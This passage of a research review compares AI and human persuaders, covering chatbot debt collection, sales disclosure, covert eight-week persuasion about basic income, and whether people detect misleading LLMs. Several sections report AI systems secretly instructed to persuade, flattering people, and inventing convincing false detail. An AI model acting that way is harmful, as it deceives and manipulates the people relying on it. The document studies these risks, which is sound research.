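Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14, so length could explain its lead here too. Liu and colleagues instead emphasise confident wording, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In their statistical model, such words account for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8. The amount of text accounts for 4.8 points, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Because Claude wrote so much more than the humans, it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of anything else about Claude. The evidence for confident wording is statistically clearer, but it doesn't show that length mattered less.

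Confidence is also unlikely to explain the AI's lead in the policy experiments. The AI used fewer words expressing confidence than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for this difference didn't reduce its lead.

A follow-up with the LLM DeepSeek v3 suggests that writing more isn't always enough to out-persuade humans. DeepSeek wrote about 51 words per question and used confident words more often than Claude did. It still had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people (34.7 percent against 28.2). The humans in this comparison came from the earlier experiment, so small differences between the groups may not mean much. On a trivia question, though, one convincing fact may be enough to persuade someone, and more text may add little.

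### Endurance and patience

Throughput gives a machine its advantage within minutes, before anyone has had much time to tire. Many of the human persuaders in the policy experiments held several conversations back to back, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their effectiveness. The slowed AI's conversations also lasted just as long, yet it lost its lead. Endurance within a single chat therefore can't explain why the full-speed AI was more persuasive.

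In the quiz experiments, people resisted the machine more as time went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, while the humans stayed about as persuasive as they began. At that rate, Claude's lead would have been about 4 points by the tenth question. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident in the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one were also less likely to follow it afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that these people had learned to distrust it. They may also have grown bored with its style, since Claude repeated phrases more than the humans did, according to an LLM that rated the chats.

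No comparable experiment has tested constant availability. The week-long texting study couldn't separate the effect of availability from that of good listening. In the policy experiments, listeners waited longer for a human partner than for an AI one, and this didn't affect the AI's lead. However, a short wait for a stranger in a paid study is very different from needing someone to talk to in the middle of the night. An experiment could test availability by giving everyone the same LLM and letting some participants reach it only during working hours.

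The evidence on even temper is also indirect. Listeners in the charity experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on nearly everything else. Some may have given high ratings to whoever had convinced them. To isolate the effect of even temper, researchers would need to compare a calm AI with one that makes the same arguments but becomes irritable.

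A persuader that never gets frustrated may also seem impossible to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an LLM argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

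The label caused this effect, because the same kind of system wrote the replies in both groups. The result differs from the earlier experiments in which an AI label made no difference or reduced persuasion. Those experiments dealt with politics, vaccines and conspiracy theories, and people may be more willing to stop arguing about exercise. Tomaino attributes the extra persuasion to weaker resistance. If that is right, the effect depends on what people believe about machines, and it could disappear if they came to see chatbots as easy to persuade.

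### Persuasion over weeks

A persuader who can return every day has an advantage if the effects of one conversation fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners from their policy experiments for their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI still led by 1.5 points. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

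In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people over several weeks. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

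The eight weeks of hints shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot had few chances to argue its position on basic income. The researchers had chosen a subject that should come up easily, but it appeared in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants with a persuasive chatbot never encountered it. Participants had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was arguing for it and 1.8 if it was arguing against it. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per such conversation, or roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, fewer than the 212 in the single open conversation.

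The experiment therefore tested occasional hints more than sustained persuasion. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect built up from week to week. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than those whose chats offered the fewest. But the first group averaged only 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the second, and that difference is too small to show whether the effect would build up over twenty or fifty conversations.

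More persistence would also have made the chatbot's attempts to persuade easier to notice. Even with so few hints, participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot raised the subject every day should expect a stronger reaction.

Tadepalli argues that despite AI's success in experiments, there is no evidence that it is similarly persuasive in the real world. Lack of opportunity could explain much of this for politics, which most people rarely discuss with a chatbot. It would be less of an obstacle for a romance scammer, whose target already wants to talk every day, or for a debt collector, who has an overdue account to discuss. No one has tested whether the effect of repeated open persuasion builds up in such cases or whether people learn to resist it, as they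 did in the quiz.

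## When does a machine get no more compliance than a person, or less?

The clearest case of a machine doing worse than people comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to online shoppers and uses both AI and human callers to chase late payments. Borrowers who complied had to pay, whereas most participants in the persuasion experiments only had to change an opinion.

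The AI's voice was easy for borrowers to recognise as synthetic. It told them how much was overdue, asked them to pay within two hours, and warned of late fees and damage to their credit record. Software sorted each reply into one of seven categories and chose a scripted response. Human callers also had templates but could depart from them, and they earned more if they collected more.

### Two experiments on late borrowers

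The company's rules created a natural experiment. AI callers permanently handled nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left to repay, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the type of caller. Choi and colleagues applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to more than a million debts of 100 to 500 yuan.

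They measured how much of the overdue amount borrowers had repaid, giving slightly less weight to later payments. About a month after the due date, borrowers just below the threshold had repaid 9 percentage points less of what they owed than those just above it. The gap was still about 5 points after a year. It eventually shrank to about 2 points among borrowers with good credit scores and was largest among those with poor ones. Creditworthy borrowers may need only a reminder, which a machine can deliver, while the others need persuading.

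Part of this gap may come from the pressure of calls to other people rather than from conversation with the borrower. From the sixth day, callers were more likely to ring the parents or colleagues of people with debts above the threshold.

The company also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it took a random 10 percent of them and assigned half to human callers from the start and half to AI callers through day 5, then to human callers. On the first day of calls, the share of the overdue amount collected was 9 percentage points lower for the AI callers. By day 5 the gap was 12 points, with human callers having collected roughly 50 percent and the AI about 38. After human callers took over the AI's cases, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30.

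The repayment gap never fully closed, and borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with a machine did lasting damage to the company's relationship with its borrowers. As a check, they looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human caller, and found that their repayments soon caught up. But those calls had reduced repayment by only 1 to 1.5 points, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

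### Do promises to a machine count for less?

Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered, so that the number of calls would not affect the result. Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter, and the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower.

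Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a human. This is surprising, because someone who makes a promise even to a weak persuader should be fairly willing to pay.

Recording errors and slower follow-up may explain part of the 20-point gap, but they leave much of it unexplained. A research assistant read 100 calls in which the AI had recorded a promise and found one in only 84. If borrowers who hadn't promised were 25 points less likely to pay, such errors would account for about 4 of the 20 points. When the AI called again on the same day, it also waited longer, about 214 minutes after a promise compared with 95 for a typical human caller. Based on differences among human callers, Choi and colleagues' figures suggest that this delay reduced repayment by about 4 percent of the overdue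 amount among borrowers who had promised.

Choi and colleagues propose that borrowers feel less moral obligation to a machine, which may be because they think they owe it nothing or because they find it less shameful to break their word to something that can't think badly of them. They cite a 2016 study by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. The meta-analysis of 146 studies by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues also found that people feel less guilt towards machines. However, the AI also handled conversation poorly, and ended the call when a reply fitted none of its categories. The experiment changed the caller's voice, flexibility and apparent humanity all at once, so it can't separate the effect of being seen as a machine from the effect of how the caller behaved.

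A European survey experiment tested more directly whether human collectors make people feel judged. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people to imagine owing €89.99 for headphones and to read a script of a phone call about the debt. On a five-point scale, readers felt more stigmatised when the collector was human (2.40) than when it was an AI (2.09). They also rated the human as slightly fairer and more empathetic. They trusted the information equally (4.23 for both), and their stated willingness to pay was the same within the margin of error.

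This may mean that a machine can spare debtors some shame at no cost to the lender, which would suit a collection company such as PAIR Finance, where two of the three researchers work. But nobody in the study owed or paid anything, and in both scripts the debtor had already accepted an instalment plan. The scripts also differed in more than the label. The human collector said it would have been better to get in touch earlier, while the AI thanked the debtor for being honest. Readers may have felt judged because the human collector reproached them.

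More recent evidence suggests that people can keep their word to a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, an LLM. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. Participants cooperated with the LLM in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84 percent when they could chat by text before the game. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When players could chat before every round, cooperation was about 8 points higher with the LLM than with a person, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

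These players had a selfish reason to keep their promises, though. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points each. Someone who defects from the start, against a partner who then stops cooperating, can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The result shows that an agreement with a machine can hold when breaking it leaves a person worse off, but not that people feel morally bound by the agreement, which Choi and colleagues doubt.

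### Sales calls from a declared machine

In the debt experiments, the machine's voice revealed that it was a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of disclosure by comparing sales calls in which the same kind of chatbot did or didn't say what it was. More than 6,200 customers of a lender received a highly structured call from a chatbot or a person offering to renew a loan. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed that it was a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 percent.

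For every 100 sales the chatbot made without disclosing that it was a machine, inexperienced workers would have made about 25, and the chatbot would have made about 20 with disclosure. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities had not changed. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

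This effect is far larger than any in the experiments on political messages, where an AI label made almost no difference. One likely reason is that people had agreed to take part in those experiments and most read the message whatever its label, whereas someone who gets an unexpected sales call is looking for a reason to end it. Luo and colleagues found that the result held after accounting for customers who hung up, but that doesn't rule out customers who stayed on the line and stopped listening.

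In one sales study, an AI that disclosed what it was did about as well as human staff. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an LLM trained on commercial conversations, on 20 websites where human staff also answered text chats. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who chatted with it, 11.26 percent went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with staff.

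Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The comparison also covers only visitors who sent a message, so it leaves out anyone who saw that the assistant was an AI and never wrote to it. An ordinary LLM might not have done as well, since across a wider group of 100 sites, Javo's conversion rate was 22 percent higher than that of a leading general-purpose model. Still, these shoppers had come to the site themselves and may have had a question, so an AI label plausibly puts off a smaller share of them than of people who never wanted the call.

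### More trust, same decision

A machine can also win people's trust without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it by text with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser which kind they had. The sample of 572 included the human advisers.

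Participants trusted the LLM much more, rating it 5.64 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human advisers (d = 0.92). They also found it more convincing and more sycophantic. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

The most likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing. When they named an amount, the LLM suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. The LLM adapted its advice to what the participant had in mind. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87 percent of its conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 percent of theirs. When the researchers asked the LLM directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so its suggestions to participants did not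 follow a fixed rule about fair shares.

Trust can change a decision only if the advice differs from what the person would have done anyway. Suppose someone plans to give £30 and her adviser suggests £36. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, she will donate £31.80. If she trusts the adviser more and gives it a weight of 0.6, she will donate £33.60. But if the adviser presses for the full £97, the same two weights lead to donations of about £50 and £70. High trust in a machine may therefore matter little when the machine is giving friendly advice, but a lot when somebody instructs it to get as much money as it can. The AI that out-raised professional canvassers had that instruction.

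Maier's experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The reported intervals are compatible with the LLM lowering donations by about £8 relative to human advice, or raising them by £3. Only 64 percent of participants with a human adviser believed they had one, although excluding the others didn't change the main results.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows a similar gap between what people think of a chatbot and how much it persuades them. Covert hints about universal basic income barely changed participants' opinions of it and left their trust in the chatbot unchanged. A single open conversation changed opinions a lot, even though participants could tell that the chatbot had an agenda. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn.

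Secrecy doesn't seem to explain why the hints were weak. In a separate test before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. In some cases, it had secret instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of hints, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The hints came without a conversation about the subject, and even among participants they reached, their estimated effect was only 0.07. The experiment had no human persuader, so it can't show whether a person dropping the same hints would have been more persuasive.

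### What separates the wins from the losses

The table compares these results with the experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage for AI.

| Experiment | Medium and period | Did people know it was a machine? | What it wanted from them | Machine compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Text, 2025–26 | Not told | A change of opinion | Better |
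| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Text, 2026 | Not told | Up to £1 of a bonus | Better |
| Choi and colleagues | Voice, 2021–22 | Easy to recognise | An overdue payment | Worse |
| Luo and colleagues, undisclosed | Voice, by 2019 | Not told | A loan renewal | Equal to proficient workers |
| Luo and colleagues, disclosed | Voice, by 2019 | Told at the start | A loan renewal | Much worse than proficient workers |
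| Tannenbaum | Text, 2026 | Told | A purchase or booking | Equal |
| Maier and colleagues | Text, 2026 | Told | Nothing in particular | Equal |

Cost alone can't explain why machines did worse than people, because the charity donations were also real money. But the donors gave part of a small bonus the researchers had just paid them, while the average overdue payment at the Chinese lender was 1,128 yuan, or about $160. People may well resist a machine more when more money is at stake, but none of these experiments varied the amount while keeping everything else the same.

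Moral pressure may matter more than cost. Charities also appeal to people's conscience, but a donor may not know what her 50 pence would achieve, and the AI could tell her. A late borrower usually knows that she owes the money and what will happen if she doesn't pay. More facts won't help much if she doesn't feel that she has to pay today. If so, machines do best at giving people reasons they lack, and worst with people who know the reasons but need someone to hold them to account. The smaller gap among creditworthy borrowers doesn't settle the matter, because they may also have had the money to hand.

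All of the machine's clear wins over people in conversation came in text. This makes sense if its advantage depends on delivering a lot of information. The average AI debt call lasted 28 seconds. At 150 words a minute, that is about 70 words from both speakers combined, roughly a quarter of what the AI in the policy experiments wrote in a single message. But voice alone isn't an obstacle, since Luo's undisclosed chatbot matched proficient workers on the phone.

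Disclosure reduced compliance most when the machine had interrupted someone to ask for something, and little or not at all when people had chosen to talk or were taking part in a study. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, yet it persuaded them more often than human advisors did. Requiring machines to identify themselves would therefore probably protect people better from cold calls than from chatbots they choose to consult.

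The age of the system is the hardest condition to judge, because the two experiments least favourable to machines are also the oldest, and both used scripted phone calls. The Chinese lender upgraded its AI five times during the study. The most effective upgrade raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, and the gap with human callers stayed wide. The upgrades mainly improved how well the software understood speech. The AI never became as flexible as a current LLM, so the experiment can't show how much a more flexible system would narrow the gap.

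Debt collection may still be difficult for LLMs. *Everyone is unique* (2026), which introduces a debt-collection benchmark with many types of borrower, found that most existing models succeeded in fewer than 75 percent of scenarios, though it doesn't show whether human collectors would do better. Lenders are already using AI collectors despite this uncertainty. According to Futurism, one startup, Altur, now uses AI agents to place more than 2.5 million debt calls a month.

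Better machine voices could remove the cue that made borrowers less cooperative. But Choi and colleagues point out that if people can no longer tell whether a caller is human, they may assume that every caller is a machine, and human collectors would then lose their advantage.

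## Can people tell when a machine is wrong or misleading them?

A persuasive machine does less harm if people notice when it is wrong. Listeners in the policy experiments rarely noticed inaccurate claims, but policy questions have no agreed right answer, so those experiments can't measure how often people come to believe something false. Jones and colleagues used questions with correct answers and controlled how often the advisor argued for the correct one.

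### Advisors with a track record

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level falls, because a rock in a boat displaces its own weight in water, while a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. In a trial run with 90 students, 19 percent got this right, and average accuracy across all questions was 47 percent.

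Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table gives the share who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

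| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Initial confidence on fifth question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 95% | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | |

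With feedback, participants relied much more on an LLM that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the LLM's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the LLM always argued against a right answer that the participant held confidently. Without feedback, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48 percent of participants to abandon the right answer, compared with 38 percent for an LLM with a perfect record. These two groups had fewer than 100 participants combined, so the difference could easily be chance.

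It may seem worrying that 67 percent of participants abandoned a correct answer for an LLM with a perfect record, but this was a reasonable thing to do. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant knows this and gives her own answer a 55 percent chance of being right. She also estimates the LLM's accuracy at five in six, which is a cautious reading of four right answers out of four. If the two disagree, the chance that she is the one who is right is

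(0.55 × 1/6) / (0.55 × 1/6 + 0.45 × 5/6) ≈ 0.20

so she should switch. If the LLM has been wrong four times out of four, the same calculation gives her an 86 percent chance of being right, and she should keep her answer. Most participants with feedback did what this calculation recommends.

Participants did less well when they had no firm view. In the first experiment, 61 percent switched to the answer of an LLM that they had seen fail four times, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance. With only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can pick the other answer. Participants in this group rated the LLM's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still didn't pick the other answer.

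Participants didn't believe everything they were shown. In the third experiment, some of them got a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. Only 17 percent adopted the wrong answer after a hint, compared with 42 percent after a conversation. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, which attributed the hint to "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation to "an advisor". Feedback also affected how people used hints. With feedback, 25 percent followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6 percent followed one from a source that had always been wrong. People can therefore learn how far to rely on a source by tracking how often it is right, even without a conversation.

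### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that an unfamiliar LLM was highly persuasive from the start, and that participants relied on it less once they saw it fail. They had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the LLM more as it proved accurate. The first experiment measured how often the LLM persuaded participants who disagreed with it. Between the first and fourth questions, this rate rose from 80 to 95 percent for an LLM that was always right, but fell from 77 to 54 percent for one that was right half the time and from 56 to 35 percent for one that was always wrong.

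A good record may still make GPT-5 more persuasive. It persuaded 83 percent of the participants it disagreed with in first conversations, and 90 percent in fifth conversations when it had a perfect record, which is not a statistically significant rise. But in most of those first conversations it was arguing for the right answer, which is easier. In first conversations where it was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, it persuaded 74 percent, and the rise from 74 to 90 percent was narrowly significant.

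Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and "is lost rather than gained". However, they measured success after the conversation, so a high starting rate may reflect good arguments as much as trust. The LLM's hints help separate the two because they contained no arguments. About 30 percent of participants who disagreed with the first hint adopted its answer, compared with roughly 6 percent expected by chance. People therefore gave the LLM's answers some weight even without arguments, but its arguments probably influenced them more.

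Human advisors gained almost nothing from a perfect record, with a success rate of 50 percent in first conversations and 51 percent in fifth ones. Participants estimated that always-right human and LLM advisors had made errors at similar rates, but rated the LLM's reliability at 5.4 out of 7 and the human's at 4.3. The humans' explanations may have made them seem less reliable. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". People may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to its next answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

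The researchers also used another LLM to label the transcripts and looked for features that predicted success. Flattery was the most reliable predictor. When the persuading LLM flattered a participant in its opening message, the odds of winning that person over were about 2.5 times as high, which would raise a success rate of 70 percent to about 85 percent. The LLM was flattering participants while arguing against their answers.

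This is only a correlation, and participants who seemed friendly or open to persuasion may have received more compliments. Flattery is also unlikely to be the main source of the machine's advantage. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8 percent of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40 percent, yet GPT-5 easily outperformed the human advisors.

### Mistake or malice

Someone who notices that a machine is wrong still has to work out why. An honest mistake about canoes gives her little reason to doubt its advice on money, but if its operator instructed it to mislead her, she should doubt everything it tells her.

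Participants in the first experiment could not tell whether the LLM had made errors or someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. Those with the always-wrong LLM rated the likelihood of errors at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood of such instructions at 5.9. The LLM could have answered the questions correctly but was following instructions. People who assume a deceptive machine made an honest mistake may check its claims on the topic where they noticed the problem and keep believing it on others.

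In the groups without feedback, participants also often resisted false claims on the early questions, where they felt confident, but this didn't make them any warier of the same LLM on the fifth question. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to decide that the LLM was unreliable.

### Arguing for the truth

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, people could resist a misleading machine without knowing anything about its record. The clearest comparison comes from the fourth experiment, in which advisors were equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer on the fifth question.

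| Advisor | Success arguing for the right answer | Success arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

Human advisors were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the right answer than for a wrong one, by 32 points. GPT-5's advantage was 15 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 was about as persuasive when arguing for a wrong answer as a person was when arguing for a right one. The difference between the two advantages was not significant either, so the experiment was too small to establish that being right affects persuasiveness less for LLMs than for people.

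Much of the human advantage came from people arguing against what they believed. Advisors assigned an answer that differed from their own first answer succeeded 74 percent of the time when the assigned answer was right and 26 percent when it was wrong. For advisors who defended their own first answer, the gap was much smaller, 56 percent against 43, and could have been due to chance. People seem to find it hard to make a good case for something they know to be false. Models may not have this difficulty, or it may be less visible in their arguments.

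In the four experiments combined, an LLM arguing for the truth was more persuasive than one arguing against it by about 1 point among participants who began 50 percent confident in their answer, and by about 17 points among those who began 90 percent confident. Greater confidence went with much more resistance to persuasion among participants who were right, but hardly any more among those who were wrong. If confidence had only made people stubborn, it should have protected wrong answers too. People with the right answer probably knew some of the reasons for it, and could use them to test what the LLM told them.

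The advantage appeared only in conversation. On the early questions of the third experiment, in the groups without feedback, the LLM won 81 percent of disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for hints were 25 and 32 percent. In a conversation, the advisor has to spell out an argument that the listener can question, which a one-line hint doesn't provide. Conversation therefore makes a machine more persuasive in general, but also gives a knowledgeable listener a better chance of detecting false claims.

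Listeners are often less sure of themselves, though. In these experiments, participants were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their first answers.

### Why fluent text hides mistakes

People who are making something up often hesitate while they think of the next claim, keep details vague because each one takes effort and could expose them, and contradict themselves because a false story is hard to keep consistent. These signs are far from perfect even in people, and they are weaker still in an LLM, which is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

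Hesitation is the easiest sign to remove. A text chat hides pauses within a sentence, and software controls how long a reply takes to appear. GPT-5's messages arrived about as far apart as the human advisors' (30 seconds versus 32) only because the researchers delayed them according to their length. The delay gave no indication of how well supported a claim was.

Specific detail can mislead readers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations by GPT-3, an older LLM, for why a news headline was true or false. One false headline said that the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation stated only that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a named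 campaign and a stop in Raleigh. A reader who takes specific detail as a sign of knowledge would believe the deceptive explanation.

Even careful people find such details hard to check. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the work that also covered trivia, lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. In its "honest" explanation the box has matte black paint, and in its "deceptive" one the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange. The researchers had each checked the explanations after instruction from a professional fact-checker. The error is in a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

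Inconsistency has been a more useful sign, but it may be disappearing. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations, because simple arithmetic contradicts that answer. Overall, LLMs conceded in 8 percent of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer, and in only one of 1,467 when arguing for a right one, so a concession was excellent evidence that the LLM had been wrong. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Those conversations did not include the sourdough question, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the wrong-answer conversations on the remaining questions.

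When LLMs defended wrong answers, they used less mathematics, appealed less to general principles such as scientific laws, and were more likely to begin by granting that the listener's view was understandable than when they defended right ones. These differences are averages over thousands of conversations, and a listener in a single chat has no honest version of the argument to compare it with.

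### Explanations and length

People often ask a machine to explain its answer so they can judge whether it is right. Danry and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps when the machine is wrong. In their experiment, 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only the AI's label of true or false for each headline, while others also saw a reason.

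A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, making wrong labels roughly 40 to 45 percent more effective. This is good evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to see labels with or without explanations.

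Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive, because people's first impressions were probably often right. Someone who first rated a true headline 4 can move only 1 point towards "definitely true" but 3 points towards "definitely false", so a deceptive explanation can change her rating more. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

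Explanations from a machine that isn't trying to deceive anyone can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people LLM answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

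In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with short ones (typically 24 to 34). People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may help explain why GPT-5's long messages worked so well, although longer messages can also contain more reasons.

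Participants in these experiments also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models tended to get wrong, so only 50 to 63 percent of the answers were right. Models are right more often in everyday use, so people's high confidence would be less misplaced there. It is a more serious problem that people are poor at picking out the wrong answers, because greater average accuracy doesn't fix that.

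Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound sure. Developers train them partly on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

People became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they answered no more questions correctly, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Wording that conveys uncertainty also depends on the cooperation of whoever deploys the machine, and someone who wants to mislead people will have it sound certain.

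### Mistakes that anyone could check

Few people can check a claim about a news event or a physics problem in their heads. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles need almost no outside knowledge and have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which anyone who can add can confirm.

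In three experiments, 1,372 participants could consult an AI chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. In an experiment with 359 people, chatbot users followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Participants therefore noticed only a small share of the errors. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants' accuracy fell to about 31 percent when the advice was wrong, and that access to the chatbot made them more confident even in their wrong answers.

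Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term may be too strong for some participants. Those who chose to consult the chatbot probably found the puzzle hard, and someone who would have got it wrong anyway does no worse by copying a wrong answer. But even people who couldn't solve the puzzle could have checked the answer with one line of arithmetic, so many evidently didn't check.

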